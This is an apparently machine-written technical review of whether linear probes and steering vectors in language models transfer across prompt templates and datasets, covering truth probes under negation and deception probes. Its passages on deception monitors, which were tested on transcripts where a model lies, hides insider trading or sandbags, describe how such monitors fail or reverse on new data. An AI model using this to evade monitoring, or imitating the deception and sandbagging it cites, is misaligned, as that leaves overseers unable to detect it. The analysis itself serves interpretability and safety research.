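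$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}} \quad \text{as } z \to \infty.$$

Both the AUROC and the weighted cosine rise steeply when $s$ is small and level off when it is large. They level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line with a slope of about $1/\sqrt\pi \approx 0.56$:

| Gap $s$ | Weighted cosine (large $z$) | AUROC | Straight line |
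|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the worked example, $s$ is 1.79, and probe A has an AUROC of 0.90 on template B even though the plain cosine is 0.2. If the noise were four times as large, the AUROC would fall to 0.62, but the plain cosine would still be 0.2. The plain cosine alone therefore can't predict transfer, because it doesn't depend on how much the test data vary.

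The $R^2$ of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks because, when $z$ is large, the weighted cosine is in effect another measure of how well probe A classifies the test data. The reference probe then gives nearly the same score to every positive example and a nearly constant lower score to every negative one, so its scores carry the same information as the labels. The limit $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is exactly the correlation between probe A's scores and the labels.

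The experiments of Ying and colleagues are close to this limit. Their estimates of $z$ exceed 20 for every dataset and average more than 100 in every condition. These estimates come from the half of each dataset that also trained the reference probe, which contained at most about 2,000 examples in thousands of dimensions. With so few examples, a linear probe can separate its training data almost arbitrarily well, but it would probably separate new examples much less well. Ying and colleagues measured AUROC on the other half. Their result therefore largely means that probe A's correlation with the labels on one half of a dataset predicts its AUROC on the other.

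Ying and colleagues also identify several conditions under which the straight-line relationship weakens:

| Change | Tested on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance within classes instead of over all the test data | Truthfulness datasets | 0.83 |
| Difference of means as the reference probe | Truthfulness datasets | 0.79 |
| Poorly separated classes ($z$ from 0.1 to 2) | Simulated data | 0.67 |
| Unequal classes (down to 0.4% in one class) | Simulated data | 0.84 |

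When weighted by the within-class covariance, the cosine is $s/z$. It never levels off, so it no longer follows the AUROC curve. When the classes are poorly separated or unequal, each dataset has its own slope, so one line can't fit them all. The difference-of-means result matters most for template dependence because Noël and many others use that method. The weighted cosine of two such directions is still the correlation between their scores, but it predicts the AUROC less accurately.

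Rescaling each coordinate separately isn't enough for real activations, although it was in the two-dimensional example. When Ying and colleagues used only the variance of each coordinate and ignored correlations between coordinates, $R^2$ fell to 0.438 for truthfulness and 0.002 for the general language benchmarks.

### What the weighted cosine leaves out

Unlike the plain cosine, the weighted cosine needs activations from the test data. The comparison with AUROC also needs test labels to train the reference probe, and a researcher who has those labels can measure the transfer AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest, but have not tested, finding the reference direction with unsupervised methods, which would allow predictions before anyone has labelled the new data.

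The weighted cosine also depends on the test set. The probes $w_1$ and $w_2$ have a weighted cosine of +0.98 on data that barely vary along the second coordinate. On data that vary equally along both, the weighted cosine equals the plain one, −0.98. If a new template made the second coordinate vary more, two monitors that had always agreed could start to disagree. The weighted cosine on the old data does not show this risk, although the plain cosine does.

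A researcher also can't tell from high agreement between probes what produces it. If the test set in the worked example contains equal numbers of true and false statements under both templates, the weighted cosine is 0.70. Most of this agreement comes from the template offset, because both probes give template B prompts higher scores on average. Without the offset, the cosine would be 0.37. A confound can have a stronger effect. On a test set of benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, a perfect format probe and a perfect context probe would rank the two groups the same way and have a weighted cosine close to 1. The weighted cosine would be lower on Devbunova's rewritten prompts, in which format and context vary separately.

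### Adding vectors to the model

The weighted cosine applies to probes that read activations. The effect of adding a vector to the activations depends on how later layers respond, and the variation in a test set may not reveal that response. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the plain cosine predicts how well added vectors work across templates.

The experiment used function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging final-token activations over prompts with five worked examples and subtracting the average for the same inputs without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, with eight templates for each. The antonym templates included "The opposite of [word] is" and "antonym([word]) =". Nadaf then added the vector from one template to the activations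 for prompts in another and counted correct answers in six models with seven to nine billion parameters.

Once the task was known, the cosine between the vectors from two templates barely helped predict accuracy. The task alone explained 40.2% to 58.5% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. This rules out a single relationship between cosine and accuracy that holds for all tasks, but the regression fits the same slope to every task, so positive and negative relationships in different tasks can cancel out. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the correlation between cosine and accuracy was +0.59 for naming an object's colour and −0.15 for spelling words backwards. Within the colour task, the cosine could account for about a third of the variance.

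Many vectors also failed despite a high cosine. Among template pairs with a cosine above 0.80, accuracy was below 0.40 in 35% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. These percentages exaggerate the harm from changing templates, partly because the counts appear to include each pair once for every layer tested, even layers where adding a vector does little. In the base Llama model, vectors for synonyms, object colours and first letters were also weak on their own templates, with an average accuracy of about 0.36. On tasks where the vectors worked at all, changing the template lowered accuracy by an average of only two to six percentage points.

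Nadaf also shuffled the pairing of cosines with accuracies to see how many such failures would occur by chance. After correction for multiple tests, the base Gemma model had more failures than expected by chance on six of the 12 tasks, while the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models had no tasks with more than expected. The failures still show that a high cosine does not guarantee that a vector works. Braun and colleagues' steering vectors, in contrast, had similar average effects despite low cosines.

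An earlier study by Nadaf, with only three tasks, had reported a correlation of −0.572 between cosine and accuracy, as if more similar vectors transferred worse. This was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. An invented example with two tasks shows how it can happen:

| Task | Cosines of three template pairs | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|
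| Vectors work | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Vectors fail | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10 |

Within each task, accuracy rises with the cosine (correlation +1). Pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of −0.78 because the task on which the vectors fail has the higher cosines. In Nadaf's earlier study, the vectors hardly worked on two of the three tasks, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected the difference between those two tasks and the one where the vectors worked.

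The paradox reappears in the larger study for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the pooled correlation is −0.187 but the average within tasks is +0.139. Nadaf attributes this to easy tasks having high cosines and high accuracy, while hard tasks have varied cosines and low accuracy. That pattern alone would raise the pooled correlation. A negative value requires tasks with high cosines and low accuracy, and spelling words backwards may be one. By Nadaf's measure, its vectors agreed more across templates than those of any other task, yet their accuracy was near zero in most of the models.

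The way Nadaf built the vectors could explain why failed vectors have such high cosine similarity across templates. Every positive prompt contains worked examples and every negative prompt lacks them, so each vector includes any effect that examples have on the activations regardless of the task. If a model learns little about the task from its examples, this general effect could make up most of the vector and be similar under every template. Vectors from different tasks would then also have high cosine similarity, but Nadaf didn't test this.

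## What transfer between datasets shows

Two probes with a low cosine can still transfer well if the test data contain little noise. As before, the transfer AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $s$ is the gap between the test classes' average scores in standard deviations. If the noise in dataset B is independent with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, probe A's gap on B is

$$s = \frac{\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\cos(w_A, \delta_B)}{\sigma},$$

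where $\delta_B$ is the difference between B's class means. Only the part of that difference along A's direction counts. For difference-of-means probes, $\delta_B$ is probe B's direction, so $\cos(w_A, \delta_B)$ is the ordinary cosine between the two probes. In the worked example it stays at 0.2 whatever the noise, but the AUROC does not:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Probe B on template B | Probe A on template B |
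|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

A low transfer score can therefore mean that A's direction is a poor match for B, or that B's classes overlap so much that no linear probe would do well. Comparing the score with that of a probe trained on B helps to separate the two. If probe B is the best linear probe for its data, the ratio

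$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{A\to B})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{B\to B})}$$

is the share of the achievable gap that probe A captures. It is 0.2 in every row of the table. The ratio is useless when probe B scores 1.000, because rounding then hides how large the achievable gap is.

### Asymmetry and misplaced thresholds

The cosine between two directions is symmetric, but transfer between their datasets may not be. Suppose template B's noise has a standard deviation of 2 along the second coordinate, and all other noise in both templates has a standard deviation of 0.3. Probe B gives the second coordinate no weight. It classifies its own data perfectly and reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on template A. Probe A gives that coordinate most of its weight, so its AUROC on template B falls to 0.57. Something similar can happen when one dataset holds a feature constant and another lets it vary, because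 a probe trained on the first dataset can put weight on the feature without losing accuracy there.

The template offset can lower a probe's accuracy even when the probe still ranks examples well. With $\sigma = 0.1$, probe A has an AUROC of 0.999 on template B but an accuracy of 50% at its own threshold. Moving the threshold to the midpoint between template B's classes raises accuracy to 98.7%.

Many transfer studies use methods that remove the effect of threshold shifts between datasets. Marks and Tegmark centre their data and use probes without a constant term, and Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. These choices are sensible for comparing directions, but the results overstate how well a monitor with a fixed threshold would work on unfamiliar prompts.

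### A parallel in neuroscience

Neuroscientists apply the same test to brain recordings. They train a classifier to read one variable under some conditions and test it under others, a measure called cross-condition generalisation performance, which Bernardi and colleagues introduced in 2020. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect this measure to the cosine. Their example has two features, shape and colour. A probe learns to separate squares from circles using red objects and then classifies blue ones. If $\alpha$ is the cosine between the red and blue class differences, the probe's error rate is approximately

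$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{blue}}\rVert\,\alpha}{2\sigma}\right),$$

provided that the threshold moves to the midpoint of the blue classes. The formula divides by 2 instead of $\sqrt2$ because accuracy compares one noisy score with a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC compares two noisy scores. In the worked example with $\sigma = 0.3$, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of 77%.

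Yang and colleagues call $\alpha$ "abstraction" and ask what determines it during training. Their answer depends on a ratio $\nu$, the strength of the XOR of shape and colour relative to the strength of shape alone. The cosine is $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$, which matches the earlier formula for a main part and an XOR part. For a two-layer linear network, they prove that training ends at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

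where $\nu_x$ is the ratio in the network's inputs and $\nu_y$ the ratio in the outputs it learns to produce. If the XOR is as strong as shape in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) and a quarter as strong in the targets, the final cosine is only 1/3. The directions align perfectly if the XOR is absent from either the inputs or the targets.

This gives one possible reason why a trained network would keep a template-specific axis. The wording of a statement changes which words should come next, so truth and wording also interact in a language model's training targets. But the theory covers only two binary features and a symmetrical dataset, and nobody has measured $\nu$ for the text used to train language models. Yang and colleagues also prove that the nonlinear functions between layers weaken alignment. Removing them improved alignment and probe transfer in Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3.

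### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly for truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the probes classified over 95% of these statements correctly with each of three training methods. The datasets have different subjects and almost no wording in common, so a template is unlikely to explain this result.

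Other pairs of datasets matched less well. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true statements for "larger" was opposite to the one for "smaller". This would be expected if the activations mainly represented whether the first number is bigger, since that makes a "larger" statement true and a "smaller" statement false. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both datasets. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13B model for city statements and their negations, whose directions were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

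Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that a truth classifier could fail on negated statements. They took a small neural network of the kind Azaria and Mitchell had trained on the activations of affirmative statements, and tested it on statements containing "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

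Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. A general direction $g$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. A polarity-sensitive direction $p$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The class differences are therefore

$$w_{\text{affirmative}} = g + p, \qquad w_{\text{negated}} = g - p.$$

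This is the earlier two-template model, with negation as the second template. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum, and its performance on negated statements depends on which part is longer. With $g$ and $p$ perpendicular and $\sigma = 0.3$:

| Length of $g$ | Length of $p$ | Cosine | Affirmative probe on negated statements | Direction $g$ on either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
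| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.001 | 0.991 |

The last two columns give the AUROC. In the bottom row, the probe ranks negated statements almost perfectly in reverse, even though the activations contain a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. A reversal therefore shows only that the probe gave more weight to something else, not that the model lacks a shared direction.

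Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and the classes of animals, and left out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topic, $g$ had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while the AUROC for $p$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Affirmative and negated statements still needed slightly different thresholds along $g$. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

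Two dimensions capture only part of the difference between true and false statements. After the researchers centred each dataset, the first two principal components captured over 60% of the variation among the class averages. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third component of comparable size. But when they removed $g$ and $p$ from the activations, a new probe could still separate held-out true and false statements about cities, though its direction did not work on other topics. A probe trained only on cities can therefore include a topic-specific part as well as the polarity-sensitive one.

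### Is the probe or the model at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation. They argue that transfer across negation fails because weaker models represent truth inconsistently, and that even simple probes succeed on stronger ones. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of the same six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

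| Model | Topics on which transfer succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. In a separate control on animal statements, probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights, which confirms that the probes depend on what the model has learned.

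The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe at 0.55 passes even though it would be of little use, and probes at 0.45 and 0.01 count equally as failures. The trend with model size agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results, but the number of successful topics does not measure how large $g$ is relative to $p$ in any of these models.

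A probe's failure to transfer also doesn't show that the model is at fault. Bürger and colleagues found a direction that worked for both affirmative and negated statements in the same activations where an affirmative-only probe failed, and training on both kinds of statement is enough to find it. Levinstein and Herrmann are right that a probe trained only on affirmative statements lacks the data to tell $g$ from $p$. Bao and colleagues are right that how much this harms the probe depends on the model, since the same training data give a usable probe when $g$ is long enough.

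### From statements to question answering

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, as judged by another language model. The seven tasks were three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension, biology, and two kinds of mathematics problem. Probes trained on any of the three factual sets worked on the other two, but in most other combinations the probe performed much worse than one trained on the target task.

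The paper's main analysis uses the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so Azizian and colleagues overstate the difference when they call these probes nearly orthogonal. Under the equal-noise formula, a probe at that angle would still reach an AUROC of 0.74 on a task where the task's own probe reaches 0.90. The cosine also correlated only moderately with the loss of AUROC ($r = 0.59$), accounting for about a third of the variation. A correlation of this size cannot establish Azizian and colleagues' claim that low similarity caused the losses.

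Two further observations in the paper are weaker evidence for task-specific truth than they appear. Probes restricted to a few coordinates mostly used different coordinates for different tasks. The overlap was under 15% for most pairs of tasks and over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. But when several coordinates carry the same information, a restricted probe keeps one and drops the others, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. The activations also formed a separate cluster for nearly every task, and correct and incorrect answers differed less than the tasks did. These clusters indicate large offsets between tasks, which shift the threshold a probe needs but do not lower its AUROC.

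These results concern whether a model's next answer will be marked correct, whereas Bürger and colleagues' general direction concerns whether a statement the model reads is true. A model can represent the truth of statements without representing the correctness of its own answers in one consistent way. Mistakes in arithmetic and mistakes about obscure people, for example, may be represented quite differently inside the model.

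### Different answers at different layers

Poulis and colleagues repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

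Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' directions. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.10. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction dominated. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. The cosine between the affirmative and negated class differences at layer 7 is then

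$$\frac{0.10 - 0.38}{0.10 + 0.38} = -0.58,$$

almost the same as in the bottom row of the earlier table. At layer 12 it is about zero.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. But every statement in the training set is affirmative, so polarity alone could not separate the true statements from the false ones. The probes must detect a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements, and this correlation must reverse under negation. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the feature may be the close association between two names. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first statement is true.

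The earlier disagreements may partly reflect the choice of layer. Bürger and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of a closely related model, where the two directions are about equally strong, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, so the two topics that failed on that model might have succeeded at a later layer. They chose each layer by comparing the variation between classes with the variation within them. For Llama-2-7B this measure had a clear peak for only one topic, so the model's score of zero out of six may be due as much to the choice of layer as to the model itself.

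Even at later layers, probes transferred poorly to some datasets. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, even when the prompt had no instruction to judge them. The same probes did much worse on two-step arithmetic, even though it looks far more like their training data. The activations of true and false two-step equations overlap heavily at that layer, so part of the drop probably comes from the task itself.

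The direction fails more clearly on counting. One task uses true or false statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" about lists of two cities, and another uses lists of five. A probe trained on the short lists reached only 0.57 on the long ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the long lists. By the ratio at the start of this section, the first probe captured about 19% of the achievable gap. Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of statement length, because harder tasks have longer statements. They tested four models with at most nine billion parameters, so transfer may recover at different layers in larger models.

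### Deception probes on smaller models

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In 2026 an independent researcher reused Apollo's transcripts to test transfer in five open models with one to nine billion parameters. The transcripts come from three datasets. In the first, the model plays a character who may lie. In the second, it trades on inside information and may hide this from its manager. The third concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately answering badly on a test.

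The researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The average over the 30 transfers was 0.468. Probes trained on roleplaying did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones.

An average AUROC near 0.5 can hide large effects in opposite directions. The five roleplaying-to-sandbagging transfers average 0.21, while the other 25 average 0.52. Reversing the scores in those five transfers would give AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but a user would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them.

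These results do not contradict Apollo's, as the researcher acknowledges. The 70B model wrote all the responses, and the small models only processed them. A small model reading another model's lie may not be in the same state as a model that is lying. The datasets also differ in format, since the roleplaying dataset contains free conversation and the sandbagging dataset contains multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, which suggests that something other than deception made them easy to classify.

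In a follow-up, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated the selected answer. The test used 912 examples and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One roleplaying probe averaged the activations over the whole response, and a second averaged only the last four tokens:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
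| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The strong reversal appears only with the original responses and whole-response averaging. Changing either brings the AUROC much closer to chance, so the reversal cannot be a fixed relation between two concepts of deception. Format alone doesn't explain the result either, because the fixed sentence raised one score and lowered the other, and removing the responses' formatting tags had not helped in earlier trials.

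Besides changing the format, the fixed sentence removes the reasoning that was used to label responses deceptive, so the shortened answer may no longer show any deception for a probe to find. The researcher also lists as limits that the test used one fixed sentence and one final model, and that the sentence had almost no effect in an exploratory trial on Gemma-2-9B with whole-response averaging. A question's source alone predicted the sandbagging label with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe could score well, or be badly reversed, by responding to the subject of the question.

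### When two datasets share a cue

Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because any feature that varies with the label in both datasets can produce it. If the shared coordinate in the worked example tracked prompt length instead of truth, every AUROC would stay the same.

Marks and Tegmark tested one such cue, the probability that a language model assigns to the text. True statements are usually more probable than false ones, but negation reverses this, because "The city of Paris is not in" makes a model expect "France". The table shows the correlations between truth and log probability for Llama-2-70B. The last column gives the AUROC that log probability alone would achieve if it were normally distributed with equal spread in each class:

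| Dataset | Correlation with truth | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated Spanish vocabulary | −0.89 | 0.003 |

A probe that detected only probable text could therefore transfer almost perfectly from cities to Spanish vocabulary. A researcher who tested only those two datasets might wrongly conclude that the probe had found truth across unrelated topics. Testing it on the negated datasets would reveal the mistake, because the more probable statements in them are not reliably the true ones.

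Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish text ending in the most likely token from text ending in the hundredth most likely, using text that makes no factual claim. These probes were accurate on Spanish vocabulary but worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements did better on average, so probability can't account for all of their transfer. Transfer is thus much stronger evidence that a probe doesn't rely on a suspected cue when the cue's correlation with the label is reversed in the new dataset than when it stays the same.

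Researchers can use a text-only transfer control to check whether two datasets share cues in their wording. They train a word-based classifier on dataset A and test it on dataset B without refitting, as they do with the probe. If the classifier transfers as well as the probe, the datasets share a cue in their vocabulary. A text-only baseline trained and tested within one dataset can't reveal this, because the words that predict the label in A may not predict it in B.

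*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a word-based classifier as a control in its tests of correctness probes. For factual questions, this control does not rule out a probe that tracks how well known a name is. The classifier learns nothing about names absent from its training set, but a language model may respond differently to famous and obscure names. A probe could use that difference to predict correct answers on several datasets, and the classifier would not match it.

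### Transfer that holds

The same paper contains one of the stronger positive results for small models. Its probes read the activation at the end of a question, before the model starts to answer, and predict whether the answer will be correct. The three datasets are PopQA, TriviaQA and the paper's own ConfabQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat a baseline that always guesses the more common class by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 points on the other two. So they kept about 81% of their advantage, and they beat the baseline in five of the six transfers.

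Within PopQA and TriviaQA, the Llama probes also beat the best classifier built from the question text, by about 25 and 21 points. Some of this advantage could come from detecting that the model is about to refuse, since refusals were labeled incorrect and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions. When the researcher removed the refusals, about 83% of the advantage remained. This check was within each dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer between datasets depends on refusals.

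The other two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, did not show this pattern. For both, average transfer accuracy was lower than guessing the more common class would give. Qwen's probes had little to transfer because they were weak even on their own datasets. Gemma's probes beat that guess by the largest margin of the three models on their own datasets, but accuracy dropped sharply in two transfers to PopQA. A misplaced threshold can push accuracy below the guess even when the probe ranks examples well. Reporting AUROC for the same transfers would show whether Gemma's directions failed or only their thresholds.

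Llama's result is consistent with what Azizian and colleagues found for a cluster of factual tasks. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA also worked on the other two datasets, and the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Both studies suggest that a correctness direction can transfer between sets of factual questions, although the first study found this in only one of its three models.

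Probes for machine-generated text transfer more widely. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on last-token activations to tell machine writing from human writing. They reduced each layer's activations to 100 dimensions, then either averaged the scores of separate probes for each layer or trained one probe on all the layers. Their four benchmarks vary the domain, language, writing task and model that wrote the text. Outside the training domain, the probes outperformed 16 other detectors by up to 11 AUROC points, and they came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 examples.

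Quaremba and colleagues attribute this to a shared direction, since probes trained in different settings had closely aligned weight vectors. They also found that a text's score rose with the amount of machine editing, which is hard to explain by a cue present only in fully generated text. Across several domains, the activations of machine-written text varied along fewer dimensions than those of human writing, which they suggest may explain why the two are separable.

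A cue shared between datasets is less of a worry when probing for machine-written text than for truth or deception. If machine-written text has a recognisable style across domains, that style is part of what distinguishes the two classes, so a probe that detects it is doing what its users want. The probe would still fail on a model that writes differently. For a deception probe, a style common to the deceptive examples in two datasets would be a confound, even if it produced equally good transfer.

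## Finding a direction that works across templates

A probe trained on one template learns a mix of the shared axis, $s$, and that template's own axis, $u_t$. To isolate the shared axis, researchers can centre each template's activations, average the probe directions from several templates, train one probe on all the templates together, or erase the unwanted directions. These methods remove different terms of the additive model, $x = o_t + y\,(s + u_t) + \varepsilon$, and none is certain to leave only $s$.

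### Centring each template on its own mean

Centring subtracts each template's average activation from the activations of all its prompts. If half of the statements under each template are true, this removes the offset $o_t$ and leaves the class difference $s + u_t$ unchanged. Centring therefore corrects a probe's threshold on a new template but doesn't change the probe's direction or its AUROC.

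*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. If we treat the templates as the classes, centring gives each one an average of zero, so no linear probe can identify a prompt's template. A linear probe can still identify the template among the true statements alone, because their averages are $\tfrac12(s+u_A)$ under template A and $\tfrac12(s+u_B)$ under template B.

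Centring shrinks the difference between true and false statements when the templates contain different shares of true statements. If every A statement is true and every B statement is false, each template's average is also a class average, so subtracting it removes the concept along with the offset. If 90% of A statements and 10% of B statements are true, the difference between the pooled class averages keeps the direction it would have with balanced templates but only 36% of the length, so sampling noise distorts it more.

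A similar problem arises when a probe is used as a monitor. If one conversation in 100 is deceptive, the overall average activation is almost the same as the honest average. A probe with its threshold at the overall average would therefore flag about half of all honest conversations.

### Averaging directions

The average of $k$ difference-of-means directions is

$$\bar w = s + \frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k} u_t.$$

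If the template-specific axes all have length $b$ and are perpendicular to the shared axis and to one another, their average has length $b/\sqrt k$. The cosine with the shared axis is then

$$\cos(\bar w, s) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/k}}.$$

The table uses the lengths from the worked example, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, with $\sigma = 0.3$. The new template has its own unrelated axis, also of length 2.

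| Templates averaged | Cosine with the shared axis | AUROC on a new template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.99 |

As templates are added, the AUROC improves faster than the direction. With nine templates, the AUROC is close to its maximum, but the averaged direction is still 34 degrees from the shared axis. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with that axis would take 37 templates. In Noël's framings, the specific parts are about 1.6 times as long as the common part, so by the formula a cosine of 0.9 would take about 11 unrelated framing pairs.

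All of this assumes that the template-specific axes are unrelated. If every pair instead has a cosine of $c$, their average never becomes shorter than $b\sqrt c$, however many templates the researcher adds. With $c = 0.5$, the averaged direction's cosine with the shared axis can't exceed 0.58, the value that two templates with unrelated axes give.

Templates written by one person are likely to share features. If all of them are affirmative, for example, averaging the directions found on them doesn't shrink the polarity-sensitive component, and the probe may still fail on negated statements. A few templates that differ in many respects can therefore be more useful than dozens of paraphrases.

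### Training one probe on many datasets

Pooling equally large, balanced datasets and taking the difference of means gives the same direction as averaging the differences from each dataset. A pooled logistic probe can do better, because differences between templates count as variation within each class, and the probe gives less weight to directions where that variation is large. For the two templates in the worked example, the $\Sigma^{-1}$ direction is proportional to (1, 0.04, 0.04), which is almost exactly the shared axis. Its AUROC on a new template is 0.99.

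The method works in this example because the offset between the templates, (0, 2, 2), happens to point along the unwanted part of the average direction, (1, 1, 1). If the offset lay along a fourth coordinate, the method would return (1, 1, 1), with an AUROC of 0.91.

Researchers tried pooling datasets early on with contrast-consistent search, which fits a truth probe without labels by requiring opposite answers for a statement and its negation. One probe trained on all of the method's test datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each. But the same method could also find 20 mutually perpendicular probes that were only slightly less accurate, so the pooled probe was far from unique.

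Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested pooling on a larger scale and on tasks that the probe had not seen. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, and tested on eight datasets from the other three: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table shows average accuracy on those eight datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat, where 50% is chance:

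| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, a single benchmark | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the one tested | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The logistic probe gains about ten points when it is also trained on the other tasks' data and the test dataset, while the difference of means gains only about one. Logistic regression evidently relies more on features that work on one dataset but not on others.

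Accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The additive model predicts this because the average of the dataset-specific axes shrinks when datasets are added, but not when existing datasets get more examples.

Liu and colleagues see the result as support for a universal truthfulness direction, but some of the transfer could come from detecting machine-written text. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for many datasets, and probes can recognise machine-written text in many settings. A probe that relied on this would also work on unseen tasks whose wrong answers GPT-4 wrote. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference-of-means probe also averaged 68% on the three sentence-completion datasets, which supply their own wrong endings.

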